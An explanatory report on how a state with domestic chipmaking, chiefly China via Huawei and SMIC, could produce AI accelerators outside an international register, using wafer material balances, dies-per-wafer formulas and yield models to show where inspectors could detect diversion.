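# Undeclared production of AI accelerators at chip fabs and packaging lines

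## How an AI accelerator is made and where one could escape registration

An AI accelerator is a processor package built for the arithmetic of machine learning. It holds one or more logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculations, and usually high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is stacked vertically beside them. Developers train the largest AI models on thousands of these packages at once, so several proposals for international limits on AI depend on counting them. A register would list each accelerator's owner and location, and inspectors would check what the listed machines do.

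No such agreement exists. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, proposed a registry of this kind and argued that new accelerators would be easier to track than old ones, because fewer than 20 plants fabricate the cutting-edge chips. But a registry would miss any accelerator that was never reported to it. When a country buys accelerators abroad, outsiders can check its entries against the foreign maker's sales records. China also makes its own, and its government has authority over the designer, the fab (the plant that makes chips on silicon), the memory maker, the packaging firm and all of their records.

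So the question is whether a state with its own chipmaking could produce accelerators outside the register, in numbers that matter, without the other parties finding out. For a rough idea of "numbers that matter": IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made*, a primer from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, gives 25,000 Nvidia A100s as the reported number used to train GPT-4, the model that OpenAI released in 2023. Huawei's target for 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (2026), is 600,000 Ascend 910C accelerators. A GPT-4-sized cluster would be about 4% of that, and the 910C is a faster chip than the A100. (Today's largest clusters are many times bigger, so 4% is nearer the floor than the ceiling.)

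### From blank wafer to server

Production starts with a wafer, a disc of very pure silicon, normally 300 mm across. Suppliers commonly laser-mark each disc with a code. The code identifies the individual disc but doesn't indicate whether it will be used for accelerators, since the same blank could become phone processors or car parts.

The set of photomasks determines which product a wafer becomes. The designer sends the fab a layout, which becomes a series of masks, each a stencil for one layer. In lithography, a machine shines ultraviolet light through a mask onto a light-sensitive coating. Developing the coating leaves a pattern of gaps, and chemicals etch the material underneath through those gaps. The fab repeats this with new layers and masks over hundreds of steps, processing the whole wafer each time. The finished wafer holds a grid of identical dies.

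Before cutting the wafer, the plant normally tests it by touching fine needles to each die in turn and logging which ones work. The IAPS primer simplifies the process by placing testing after the cut, but makers of large, expensive dies generally test at both points. Testing before the cut is the earliest step at which each accelerator die can sensibly have its own register entry, because the wafer code, row and column together identify a single die. Many chipmakers already burn a similar identifier into tiny fuses on the die for their own quality control.

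A saw then cuts the wafer into dies, a step called dicing. This makes them much harder to keep count of, because they are now loose, with good ones going to packaging and bad ones to scrap. Each is about the size of a postage stamp, so a briefcase would hold hundreds.

Memory comes from a different plant. A memory maker fabricates wafers of DRAM (ordinary working memory), stacks the dies and connects them with through-silicon vias, which are vertical wires through the silicon. The resulting HBM stack does no computing.

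Advanced packaging combines the logic and memory. In the process Taiwan's TSMC uses for Nvidia's H100, machines place the logic die and the memory stacks side by side on an interposer, a base layer with wiring fine enough to carry data between them quickly. The accelerator does not exist until this step is complete. The maker then runs final test, including "burn-in" at extreme temperatures and voltages, to learn whether the package works and how much of it works. For instance, most H100 versions have six memory positions but ship with five enabled. Final test is therefore the first point at which anyone could register an accelerator with its true computing power.

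After that the package goes onto a board, and boards go into servers, typically four to eight to a machine. Grunewald and Phenicie (2023), in *Introduction to AI chip making in China*, compare a server to two pieces of carry-on luggage. (They reserve the word "accelerator" for the boxed board and call the package an "AI chip". The package is the better thing to count, since a board is easy to make and easy to swap.)

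### China's version of the chain

Huawei designs the Ascend line, and SMIC, a Shanghai foundry, fabricates the logic dies on a 7 nm-class process. "7 nm" names a process generation and no longer matches any physical dimension on the chip, according to Grunewald and Phenicie. They date SMIC's volume production of 7 nm-class chips to 2023, five years after TSMC's. As of August 2026, SMIC was still the only Chinese foundry mass-producing 7 nm-class logic, according to Tom's Hardware, so it is the sole domestic source for both Huawei and its rival Cambricon. The Next Web (2026) reported a target of 1.6 million dies for the year across all Ascend chips. Each 910C uses two dies, so 600,000 910Cs would take 1.2 million.

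CXMT is China's main hope for domestic high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and Huawei has announced HBM stacks of its own. Meanwhile, Huawei has been relying partly on HBM it bought from Samsung before US export controls tightened in late 2024. More mainland firms have advanced packaging lines, including JCET, Tongfu Microelectronics and SJ Semiconductor.

The notes to a draft treaty on the website of the book If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies describe the supply chain as "relatively easy to monitor and hard to clandestinely replicate". They cite TSMC's roughly 90% share of the most advanced logic, the Dutch firm ASML's monopoly on extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, and an HBM market of two or three firms. Those are good reasons, but they mostly describe the supply chain outside China. SMIC makes its 7 nm-class dies without EUV, so tracking EUV machines would not catch it. China's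 chain has its own bottleneck, though. If only one company can make the logic dies, inspectors at least know which company to start with.

### When to register

Registering dies at wafer test leaves few earlier steps unwatched, but it fills the register with dies that later fail and never become accelerators. Registering at final test lists finished accelerators with their measured performance, but misses anything that disappeared earlier in production. The obvious compromise is to number each die at wafer test, then record at final test which numbered dies and memory stacks went into each package. Every numbered die must then end up in a registered package, a declared store or verified scrap.

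Numbering doesn't prevent cheating, though, because the plant runs the tester and can leave a die unnumbered or give two dies the same number. It does mean that any unlisted accelerator an inspector later finds in a data centre is proof of a violation, wherever it came from. Cryptographic identity would help further. Nvidia's H100 already contains a private key that it can use to prove which chip it is, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could resist a determined state. MIRI (the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where both of them worked) takes a similar view in *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, which treats signing keys, tamper-evident seals and circuits that act as fingerprints as useful but does not rely on them alone against counterfeits.

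### Four routes around the register

Undeclared production occurs when a state makes accelerators, or parts for them, without reporting them. It can happen in four ways, which leave different traces.

Diversion is the removal of items from a declared plant without a report. For example, a wafer test might find 20 good dies, but the plant reports 17 and sends the other three out with the rejects. The reported totals for wafers and dies are still correct, and only the number of good dies is false. Outsiders don't know the plant's true yield (the share of dies that work), so a slightly lower figure looks like normal variation.

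A plant can also record accelerators as another product, such as phone processors, or as chips for a harmless customer. The wafers stay in the books and the totals balance, so an inspector has to look at the silicon itself. Something close to this has probably happened already. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that Huawei allegedly obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC through front companies. According to MERICS, a Berlin institute that studies China, Huawei allegedly placed its orders through another Chinese company that was not under restriction. In that case the false entry concerned the customer, and the foundry was apparently among those deceived. A worse case, under an agreement, would be a state having the foundry itself make the false entry.

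Undeclared stock made before the agreement poses a different problem, because inspectors arrive after its production has ended. It could consist of finished accelerators, stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) or a die bank (finished dies kept unpackaged for later). Stockpiling ahead of a rule is well documented. For example, the Institute for Progress reports that Huawei stockpiled restricted dies and HBM before US controls took effect.

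In Plan A, the AI Futures Project's scenario for a joint US–Chinese regime, the two countries could trace an estimated 98.5% of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Nobody has tested this estimate, which relies on customer records from companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. It seems too hopeful for accelerators that SMIC made for Huawei, because no foreign company holds matching records for them.

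The last route is a hidden fab, memory line or packaging line, whose existence or real purpose the state does not declare. In 2023 the Semiconductor Industry Association, the US chipmakers' trade group, warned that Huawei was building secret fabs across China with an estimated $30 billion in state funding (Bloomberg, carried by Asharq Al-Awsat as *Huawei is Building Secret Network for Chips, Trade Group Reportedly Warns*). The association is an interested party, and the secrecy it described was about hiding the fabs' owner from US sanctions, which is much easier than hiding the fabs themselves.

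Sometimes it isn't clear where a plant ends. According to the newsletter SemiAnalysis, US regulators treat two SMIC fabs as separate, and one of them is under sanctions, but an automated overhead track carries wafers between them. In production terms they are one cleanroom. If an agreement covered only one of two such buildings, wafers could leave the declared plant without going outdoors.

The earlier in the chain a state diverts production, the more of the remaining chain it has to hide. A logic die diverted at dicing is useless until someone joins it to memory on an advanced packaging line. If the declared lines are monitored, the state also needs undeclared memory and a hidden packaging line. A finished accelerator diverted after final test only needs a server.

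### Why smuggling is a separate problem

Smuggling brings finished foreign accelerators into a country in breach of export rules. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing power, estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had moved accelerators with the combined computing power of 660,000 Nvidia H100s into China, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. An estimate of a state's hidden total would have to include both smuggled accelerators and those made there without being declared.

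Smuggling and undeclared domestic production leave different kinds of evidence, however. A smuggled accelerator has a foreign maker, a seller and a border crossing. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, used Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and corporate data to find 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia processors, worth about $13.4 million, that reached Hong Kong and China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. Those shipments are a small fraction of Epoch AI's total, but outsiders could obtain records of them. An Ascend secretly diverted from SMIC's production chain crosses no border, and the only people with records of it answer to the state that is hiding it.

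Smuggling and undeclared production can overlap. Suppose a foreign foundry sells bare dies to a front company, and a plant in China then packages them with stockpiled memory. The dies are smuggled goods, but the accelerator is first assembled at the Chinese plant, so making it there without reporting it is also undeclared production.

### Hard cases

Phone processors matter most here because they are made on the same line as accelerators. SMIC makes both the Kirin 9000S, a Huawei phone processor, and the Ascend 910B on its 7 nm-class process. American Affairs describes pressure on SMIC to produce both kinds of chip for Huawei on the same stretched equipment. Phone processors are not accelerators, so a plant that truthfully reports making them, even in large numbers, is not concealing anything.

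Plan A estimates that training one frontier model on consumer devices would take 5–10% of all the phones and computers in the world, and Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* plausibly argues that no government could gather that many in secret. The concern with phone processors is that they make good cover for undeclared accelerators.

The notes to the *If Anyone Builds It* draft treaty describe the two as "easily differentiated", because an accelerator has large HBM capacity and specialised circuits for multiplying matrices. That is true of a finished package, but at the fab the HBM has not yet been attached. An inspector there would have to rely on the size of the dies, the pattern on them or the masks. All of these differ plainly between a phone processor and an Ascend, but they are also what a chipmaker most wants to keep private.

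Unpackaged dies are not yet accelerators, so a register that begins at final test would omit them unless it also counted them as parts, which it has to do. A declared die bank, or store of unpackaged dies, is then ordinary stock. An undeclared one is diversion if the plant made the dies after the agreement began, and hidden old stock if it made them before. Dies from the two cases could be identical except for age, so telling them apart depends heavily on date codes and wafer records.

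Exempting engineering samples from registration would be a mistake, because a working sample computes as well as the finished product. Every new design goes through prototypes, and Grunewald and Phenicie describe how fabs start a new process with small volumes, called risk production, before scaling up. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from MIRI, would forbid any cluster above 16 H100e outside monitored facilities. A cluster of seventeen working samples of an H100-class design would exceed that limit. The safer rule is to register every sample that powers on and computes, flag it as a sample, and treat the failures as scrap.

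The remaining route is to design a chip that falls just under the register's threshold. Designing chips to fit a limit is ordinary commercial behaviour. Nvidia designed the H20 to stay inside US export limits, and IFP counted over 1.3 million of them, worth more than $16 billion, in pending exports to Chinese companies. One buyer, Tencent, had already installed some in a facility used to train a large model. Export rules and the MIRI draft both measure a chip by its total processing performance, roughly trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers involved. For an H100 that is 989 times 16, or 15,824. If a register began at half an H100, or 7,912, a designer who stopped at 7,900 would not have to register the chip, and 100,000 of those chips would supply nearly 50,000 H100e.

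Scher and colleagues write that no bright line separates AI chips from other chips, and their draft avoids the problem by adding up the computing power and memory of a whole cluster. That works in a data centre, but chips leave a packaging plant as single packages, before any cluster exists, and someone has to decide which ones to register. A much lower threshold would catch the trimmed chip. It would also start to catch gaming graphics cards, which can train AI systems, though less conveniently, and which ship in far greater numbers to buyers unaware of the register.

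## Counting wafers and dies

Every accelerator starts as part of a wafer, whatever threshold a register sets, and people can count wafers. If inspectors knew how many wafers entered a fab and how many dies came out, they could compare those numbers with the packages on the register and ask about any difference. Nuclear inspectors have used this method for decades on material that is much harder to count.

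### The nuclear balance, applied to a fab

Nuclear inspectors divide a plant into areas and keep an account for each one, much as a bank does for its customers. The US Department of Energy's *Material Unaccounted for*, a glossary entry, gives the equation:

MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

PB is the physical stock at the start of the period, X is everything that came in, Y is everything that went out, and PE is the physical stock at the end. The part in brackets is the stock that should be there according to the records. MUF, or "material unaccounted for", is the difference between that figure and the stock inspectors find.

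In a plant that handles uranium or plutonium as liquid, gas or powder, material unaccounted for (MUF) is almost never zero, because every measurement has some error and some material sticks to the pipes. A plant that separated 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measured it to within 1% could not rule out a loss of 80 kg, and the International Atomic Energy Agency treats 8 kg as roughly enough for one bomb. Where a plant holds its material as separate items, such as fuel assemblies, the Department of Energy expects a MUF of exactly zero, and any other result needs investigating, even if the cause turns out to be a clerical mistake.

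Wafers are items too, so the fab's version can use whole numbers:

unaccounted wafers = (opening stock + wafers started − wafers shipped − wafers scrapped) − wafers found at the close

Most of the wafers found at the close are work in progress. A modern 7 nm logic chip goes through more than 80 lithography steps, according to *The Lithography Loophole*, an American Enterprise Institute report by Fedasiuk and Torres (2026). If each wafer goes through about one step a day, a line that starts 5,000 wafers a month holds about 13,000 at any moment. Suppose it opens the month with 13,000, starts 5,000, ships 4,900 and scraps 100. It should still hold 13,000. If inspectors find 12,950, then 50 are missing, enough to fill two of the sealed 25-wafer carriers that fabs use. Measurement error can't explain the gap, and the codes on the remaining wafers show which 50 to ask about.

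That is a big advantage over uranium, but fabs have their own complications. For example, SMIC's 7 nm line makes phone processors as well as accelerators, and a wafer count doesn't distinguish between them.

Scrap is a bigger problem, especially after wafer test, when the count switches from wafers to dies. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* cites industry sources who said in early 2025 that only about 20% of SMIC's Ascend 910B dies were fully functional. At that yield, four out of every five dies are recorded as something other than good. An unknown share of them still work at reduced performance, but Huawei's customers have little interest in those. Good dies could leave with the rejects because dead and working dies look and weigh the same.

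Rework causes less trouble. When a layer prints badly, the fab strips off the light-sensitive coating and exposes the wafer again. The wafer keeps its code, so the wafer count stays correct, but the machines log more exposures than they would without rework.

The balance also can't detect a wafer that the plant leaves out of its records at both start and shipment. It catches wafers that were recorded and then disappeared, but when both entries are missing, the account still comes to zero, however carefully inspectors count. To catch unrecorded wafers, inspectors need evidence of wafer starts that doesn't come from the plant's own ledger.

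### How many dies are on a wafer

The usual estimate of dies per wafer needs only the wafer's diameter d and the die's area S:

dies per wafer ≈ π(d/2)²/S − πd/√(2S)

The first term divides the wafer's area by the die's area. This overcounts because the wafer is round and the dies are rectangles, so the edge cuts through some of them. The second term corrects for this by dividing the wafer's circumference by the diagonal of a square die.

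CSIS puts the area of the Ascend 910B die at 665.61 mm², and Epoch AI gives about 665 mm² for each of the two dies in the 910C. For a 300 mm wafer, the formula's first term is 106.2 and its second is 25.8, which leaves about 80 candidate dies. CSIS also estimates roughly 80. The formula ignores the saw lanes between dies and the strip at the rim that fabs can't use. If the outer 3 mm is unusable, the count falls to about 77. An inspector inside the plant can instead count the dies on a finished wafer.

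A hypothetical line that starts 5,000 wafers a month and makes only 910B dies would produce 400,000 candidate dies a month, or 4.8 million a year. At 20% yield, 80,000 of each month's dies would be fully functional, enough for 40,000 910Cs before packaging losses. The other 320,000 dies would be scrap, weighing nearly 400 kg a month.

The same 5,000 wafers give very different counts if the line makes something else. Huawei's newer accelerator, the Ascend 950, uses two dies of about 400 mm² each, and its Kirin 9020 phone processor is 137 mm², both according to Epoch AI. The formula then gives:

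| Die | Area (mm²) | Candidates per wafer | Candidates from 5,000 wafers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910B | 665.61 | 80 | 400,000 |
| Ascend 950 | about 400 | about 143 | about 715,000 |
| Kirin 9020 | 137 | about 459 | about 2.3 million |

So an outsider who knew the exact number of 7 nm wafers could still be wrong by a factor of nearly six about the number of dies, and would not know how many of those dies were for accelerators.

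### The opening stock

The equation starts from the opening stock, and later accounts do not correct an error in that figure. Suppose a state has a million finished dies in a warehouse and declares 100,000. The hidden 900,000 are missing from the opening figure and from every closing figure after it, so the account balances every month. The error would show up only if someone found the warehouse, or if the state packaged the hidden dies on a declared line and the packages outnumbered the recorded dies.

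Huawei's large existing stockpile of dies is the first weak point of any agreement that covers China. Huawei got many of these dies from TSMC through front companies.

### How TSMC came to make Huawei's dies

Huawei had planned to make a 7 nm accelerator at TSMC in 2020, but the US government tightened its restrictions on Huawei that year, and the company lost access to TSMC for both its Ascend accelerators and its Kirin phone processors. When the Ascend 910B appeared, outsiders generally thought SMIC had made it. For example, Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's homegrown AI chip examined* compared photographs of the 910B die with the older TSMC-made 910, and described the 910B as having fewer cores and being "allegedly manufactured by SMIC".

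TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart, then analysed a 910B and concluded that TSMC had made the die. Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, had placed the order for a chip that closely resembled Huawei's. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo in October 2024, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC halts Ascend 910B shipments*, which drew on Reuters. Sophgo denied any link to Huawei.

Nobody outside the companies knew how many dies had gone through, and the first serious guess was low. In *Fab Whack-A-Mole*, written for SemiAnalysis that same month, Patel, Ontiveros and Kundojjala (2024) said Huawei had obtained "thousands" of wafers through Sophgo, its affiliate Bitmain and other Chinese design firms. They considered this small next to SMIC's volume, which they put at tens of thousands of wafers of the main Ascend die.

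Within months the estimates were far higher. Government officials gave CSIS the figure of more than 2 million dies and said that Huawei had all of them. An unnamed Taiwanese official also acknowledged to the New York Times that the chips had ended up with Huawei. IFP estimated that TSMC had made over 3 million in total for Chinese AI efforts, some of them legally. SemiAnalysis had changed its mind by September 2025, when *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) put the number that Huawei received at more than 2.9 million.

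Huawei's spending gives a rough check on these counts. Epoch AI says Huawei bought about $500 million of 7 nm wafers through Sophgo in 2024. At an assumed price of $10,000 each, that is 50,000 wafers, or 4 million candidate dies. Getting 2 million good dies from them would require a yield of about 50%, and getting 2.9 million would require about 72%. Neither yield is absurd for TSMC, so the spending doesn't show which count is right, but it does make "thousands" of wafers look much too low.

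The remaining disagreement, about 900,000 dies, is more than eleven months of good output from the hypothetical 5,000-wafer line. This was an easy case by the standards of an arms agreement, because the maker was a listed company in a friendly jurisdiction, with invoices for every wafer and regulators asking questions. IFP reported in 2025 that the US government was considering a $1 billion fine. Inspectors with access to TSMC's books could presumably get the exact number of dies, but they couldn't do that for dies made at SMIC.

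The United States responded with the "foundry rule" of January 2025, which based access to advanced production on a list of approved chip designers. CSIS warned that a listed company could still act as a front if it was paid enough. Patel and colleagues (2025) believe that Huawei still gets networking chips and data-centre processors from TSMC through shell companies. If they are right, this also leaves SMIC with more capacity to make Ascend dies.

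### What is left of the die bank

Later teardowns showed that Huawei kept using the TSMC dies well after the supply stopped. TechInsights (2025) announced in August that it had finished its first analyses of the 910C. By October it had found TSMC-made dies in multiple samples, along with memory from Samsung and SK Hynix, according to Bloomberg's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025).

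A teardown identifies who made a die, but a few teardowns can't show how many dies came from each maker. Inspectors could estimate this with a random sample. If they picked 30 packages at random and all 30 held TSMC dies, they could be 95% confident that SMIC had made fewer than about 10% of the batch. Teardown firms take whatever samples they can get, so this calculation doesn't apply to their results.

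One can attempt a material balance on the bank itself. Patel and colleagues put Huawei's shipments at 507,000 Ascends in 2024, mostly 910Bs, and forecast 805,000 for 2025, of which 653,000 would be 910Cs with two dies each. Industry sources told CSIS that about 75% of 910Cs survived packaging. If all the 2024 units were 910Bs and no 910Bs were lost in packaging, Huawei would have used about 2.4 million dies over the two years. If the bank held 2 million, SMIC must have supplied at least 400,000. If it held 2.9 million, Huawei could have used no SMIC dies and had about 500,000 left. SMIC was certainly making some, so the leftover could be much larger.

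In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected Huawei to use up its stockpile of TSMC dies within nine months, and Epoch AI estimates that the stockpile will run out during 2026. Both estimates come from models because nobody outside China has counted the dies.

A second bank of dies may be forming. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC's 2025 output to be enough for 1 million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs, far more than Huawei, which was short of memory, could ship. That would put something like a million dies into storage with no intent to deceive anyone. They also write in the same article that the TSMC bank kept Huawei supplied through 2024 and 2025, which is hard to reconcile with SMIC output on that scale unless many dies did go into storage. If an agreement began while memory was still the bottleneck, inspectors should expect a large stock of bare dies, and be suspicious if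 the declaration listed hardly any.

### Checking wafer starts from outside

It is hard to infer AI chip production from a fab's supply of blank wafers, even though every die begins as one and a fab can't make its own. A blank suits almost any chip, and fabs use some blanks only to test and calibrate their machines, polishing some of these for reuse. Foreign suppliers' sales records would help, but they will cover a shrinking share of China's supply, because Beijing wants Chinese firms to get 70% of their silicon wafers from domestic suppliers this year, according to Tom's Hardware.

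Photomasks are much better evidence of what a plant is making. A scanner can print at most about 850 mm² in one exposure, so a mask for the 910B has room for one die, while a mask for a phone processor holds several. But masks are almost no help in estimating quantity. At 275 wafers an hour, an immersion scanner can expose 5,000 wafers with a given mask in about 18 hours. One set of masks could therefore serve a declared line and an undeclared batch in the same month, and SMIC could make a second set in its own mask shop.

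Scanners are the most expensive machines in the chain. They also have the best foreign records, because ASML makes nearly all of them. For its 7 nm-class chips, SMIC uses immersion scanners instead of EUV machines. Immersion scanners project deep-ultraviolet light through a film of water to print finer features.

Fedasiuk and Torres estimated how much China's scanners could produce. ASML shipped 374 deep-ultraviolet machines in 2024, including 129 immersion scanners, and Chinese buyers accounted for 70% of its immersion sales that year, or about 90 machines. Most were of a type that prints 275 to 330 wafers an hour. Running nonstop at 275 an hour, one scanner makes 2.4 million "passes" a year, each exposing one wafer once. Without EUV, a fab has to expose each of the dozen or so most critical layers two to four times. Allowing for that, they concluded that the 90 machines could support "several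 million" 7 nm-class wafer starts.

The estimate was meant to show that export controls had left China with plenty of capacity, and it does that well, but it is far too loose to check a declaration. Ninety scanners at 2.4 million passes each make 216 million passes a year. If a wafer needs 100 immersion passes, that is enough for 180,000 wafers a month. If half of the steps can run on older, cheaper machines, the figure rises to 360,000. If every step needs immersion but the scanners manage only half their theoretical rate, which is plausible given maintenance and setup, it falls to 90,000. The ceiling therefore varies by a factor of four depending on assumptions that an outsider can't check.

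At 5,000 wafers a month and 100 passes per wafer, the hypothetical line needs 6 million passes a year. Two and a half of the 90 scanners could do that, and China has several hundred deep-ultraviolet machines in all. To notice 5,000 missing wafers a month from the total, inspectors would need to know the real capacity of the 90 scanners to within about 3%. A diversion of 2,000 wafers a month would need only one scanner.

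The ceiling is also far above what the plants make, for innocent reasons. CSIS reported that SMIC had been making about 20,000 7 nm wafers a month at SN2, its advanced fab in Shanghai, though its scanners there could have handled roughly twice as many. It was short of American machines for etching, deposition, inspection and measurement. CSIS's sources said that SMIC then obtained such machines from two other Chinese firms, SiEn and Pensun, and from Huawei's fab in Dongguan. The two firms had told their American suppliers that the machines were for less advanced chips, and had never switched some of them on. A plant's capacity can evidently jump without new imports, which makes a ceiling based on past purchases even looser.

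Scanner records would be far more useful inside a plant than outside it. If SMIC declared 60,000 advanced wafers a month, at 100 exposure passes each, the machines' logs should show 6 million passes, and an extra 5,000 wafers would add 500,000. If the plant normally reworks 3% of its exposures, that adds 180,000 passes, equivalent to about 1,800 wafers. Inspectors would therefore notice 5,000 undeclared wafers but might miss 1,000. They could improve the test by comparing layers, because rework should cluster on the difficult ones, while a hidden wafer has to go through all of them. The logs belong to the plant, but ASML's engineers regularly service many of these machines and could in principle keep their own readings.

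### What SMIC publishes

SMIC is a listed company and reports its volumes every quarter. In the second quarter of 2026 it shipped 2.9 million wafers, up 14% from the previous quarter, and ran its fabs at 93.7% of capacity, according to Tom's Hardware.

Those 2.9 million are "8-inch equivalents", a unit that converts every wafer to the area of a 200 mm disc, so one 300 mm wafer counts as 2.25. The total covers all of SMIC's fabs, processes and wafer sizes, and every product from power-management chips to accelerators. The 5,000-wafer line would contribute 33,750 a quarter, or 1.2% of the total. The total rose by about ten times that amount from the previous quarter. The 6.3% of SMIC's capacity that sat idle equals nearly 30,000 300 mm wafers a month, though much of it will be on lines that can't make 7 nm chips.

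Revenue is a slightly better signal, because advanced wafers cost much more. Industry sources quoted in the Financial Times put SMIC's 5 nm and 7 nm prices at 40–50% above TSMC's. If TSMC charges $10,000 for a 7 nm wafer, SMIC would charge about $14,500, and the hypothetical line would bring in some $220 million a quarter. That is about 7% of SMIC's $3.01 billion in revenue, compared with 1.2% of its wafers. But SMIC's average selling price rose 5.7% in that quarter for ordinary commercial reasons. A state hiding production could also pay for it some other way or not pay SMIC at all.

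For 7 nm output, outsiders rely on analysts. CSIS's sources said SMIC was aiming for 50,000 7 nm wafers a month by the end of 2025. Patel and colleagues gave a conservative estimate of 45,000 for the same date, covering everything at 7 nm and below, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. The two figures for the end of 2025 are close by the standards of this field, but they differ by 5,000 wafers a month, the size of the hypothetical line.

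An agreement could ask SMIC for monthly wafer starts on its 7 nm-class lines, broken down by mask set, which would be much more useful than its quarterly totals. The 5,000-wafer line would be 8% of a 60,000-wafer monthly total instead of 1%. The declaration would have to cover every building that can run the process, because SMIC's target for the end of 2025 was higher than SN2's planned capacity, and CSIS couldn't tell whether some of the 7 nm work would move to the fab next door.

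## How yield hides true output

If SMIC told inspectors exactly how many 7 nm wafers it started each month for each product, they could work out how many accelerator dies it had printed, but not how many of them worked. The number of working dies depends on yield, which normally only the plant and its customer measure.

### What counts as a working die

Chipmakers track several yields. Wafer yield, or line yield, is the share of started wafers that survive to the end of the line. The hypothetical 5,000-wafer line scraps 100 wafers a month, so its wafer yield is 98%. Die yield is the share of dies on the finished wafers that pass the electrical test. For accelerators this loss is much larger, and people who quote "SMIC's yield" nearly always mean die yield. (Memory stacks and finished packages have yields of their own.)

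Some dies fail because a particle or a misprinted feature has broken a circuit. Others can still compute because every circuit works, but they run too slowly or need too much power for the product. Engineers call the share of dies that meet the speed and power requirements the parametric yield. In *Fab Whack-A-Mole*, Patel and colleagues mention rumours that SMIC's parametric yield on large dies was poor.

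Makers recover some failed dies by binning, or sorting dies by what they can do and selling the weaker ones as lesser products. Designers build in spare circuits so that the maker can switch off faulty parts by blowing tiny fuses on the die. *Embracing Chaos* (Patel and Ahmad, 2023) reports that every Nvidia A100 and H100 ships with about 10% of the chip disabled.

"Yield" can mean the share of dies that are perfect or the share good enough to sell. Suppose 20% of a plant's dies are perfect, identical cores cover 80% of each die, and the product can ship with one core switched off. If defects land at random, about 46% of the dies are good enough to sell. The plant could truthfully declare a yield of either 20% or 46% for the same wafers.

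A maker can also downgrade a perfect die by blowing fuses. CSIS reports that Nvidia blew fuses on A100s to slow their links to other chips, which put them below the 2022 US export thresholds, and sold them in China as A800s. So an inspector can't assume that a die in a low bin is defective. A register would have to list as working any die that computes, whatever bin the maker puts it in.

### Why large dies fail more often

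The simplest yield model assumes that killer defects, the kind that ruin a die, land on the wafer at random and independently of each other. If D is the average number of killer defects per square centimetre and A is the area of the die, a die catches A × D of them on average. The Poisson distribution gives the chance that it catches none:

yield = exp(−A × D)

The Ascend 910B die covers 6.66 cm², so a 40% yield corresponds to about 0.138 defects per cm², and a 55% yield to about 0.09.

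A die of twice the area is like two smaller dies side by side that both have to work. If a process yields 80% on the small die, it yields 64% on one twice the size and 41% on one four times the size. The formula gives these yields for three Huawei dies at three defect densities:

| Defects per cm² | Kirin 9020 phone die (137 mm²) | Ascend 950 die (about 400 mm²) | Ascend 910B die (666 mm²) |
|---|---|---|---|
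| 0.242 | 72% | 38% | 20% |
| 0.138 | 83% | 58% | 40% |
| 0.090 | 88% | 70% | 55% |

The model does well on the one real comparison available. CSIS says about 41.5% of Nvidia's dies were free of defects when the company moved to TSMC's 7 nm process in 2020, while Apple's A12 phone processor yielded over 90% on roughly the same process at roughly the same time. Nvidia's A100 die, introduced that year, measured 826 mm², so a 41.5% yield implies 0.107 defects per cm². At that density, the model predicts a 92% yield for the A12, which is about 83 mm².

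Epoch AI thinks Huawei probably gave the Ascend 950 smaller dies than the 910C to improve yield, since Huawei was about to depend much more on SMIC. At the highest defect density in the table, a wafer would give about 54 good 950 dies but only 16 good 910B dies.

Real defects tend to cluster. A scratch crosses several neighbouring dies, or one badly adjusted machine spoils a batch and leaves the next one clean. Clustering raises the yield for a given average density, because more of the defects land on dies that are already dead. The usual correction is the negative binomial model:

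yield = (1 + A × D/α)^(−α)

A small α means heavy clustering, and as α grows the formula approaches the Poisson formula. With α = 2, a 910B die yields 40% at 0.175 defects per cm², compared with 0.138 under the Poisson formula, and 55% at 0.105, compared with 0.09. Converting a defect density into a yield requires the right α, which plants estimate from their own test results.

### Sixty thousand dies a month

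The 5,000-wafer line prints 400,000 candidate 910B dies a month. If the plant declares a 40% yield (160,000 good dies) when the true yield is 55% (220,000), it can divert 60,000 good dies a month without reporting them. Over a year that is 720,000 dies, enough for 360,000 two-die accelerators before packaging losses.

| True yield (40% declared) | Hidden good dies a month | Two-die accelerators a year |
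|---|---|---|
| 41% | 4,000 | 24,000 |
| 45% | 20,000 | 120,000 |
| 50% | 40,000 | 240,000 |
| 55% | 60,000 | 360,000 |
| 60% | 80,000 | 480,000 |

Understating yield by a single percentage point would hide almost as many accelerators in a year as the 25,000 A100s that reportedly trained GPT-4. On a line four times as large, it would hide four times as many. Patel and colleagues expect that Huawei would need at most 20,000 SMIC wafers a month to get millions of Ascend dies.

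The 15-point gap is a high estimate for SMIC today. At the defect density Nvidia had at TSMC in 2020, a 910B-sized die would yield 49%, so a true yield of 55% would mean that SMIC had achieved a lower defect density without EUV. A 5- or 10-point gap is more plausible. But for a plant of a given size, the number of hidden dies depends only on the gap, so declaring 20% and achieving 25% hides the same 20,000 dies a month as declaring 40% and achieving 45%.

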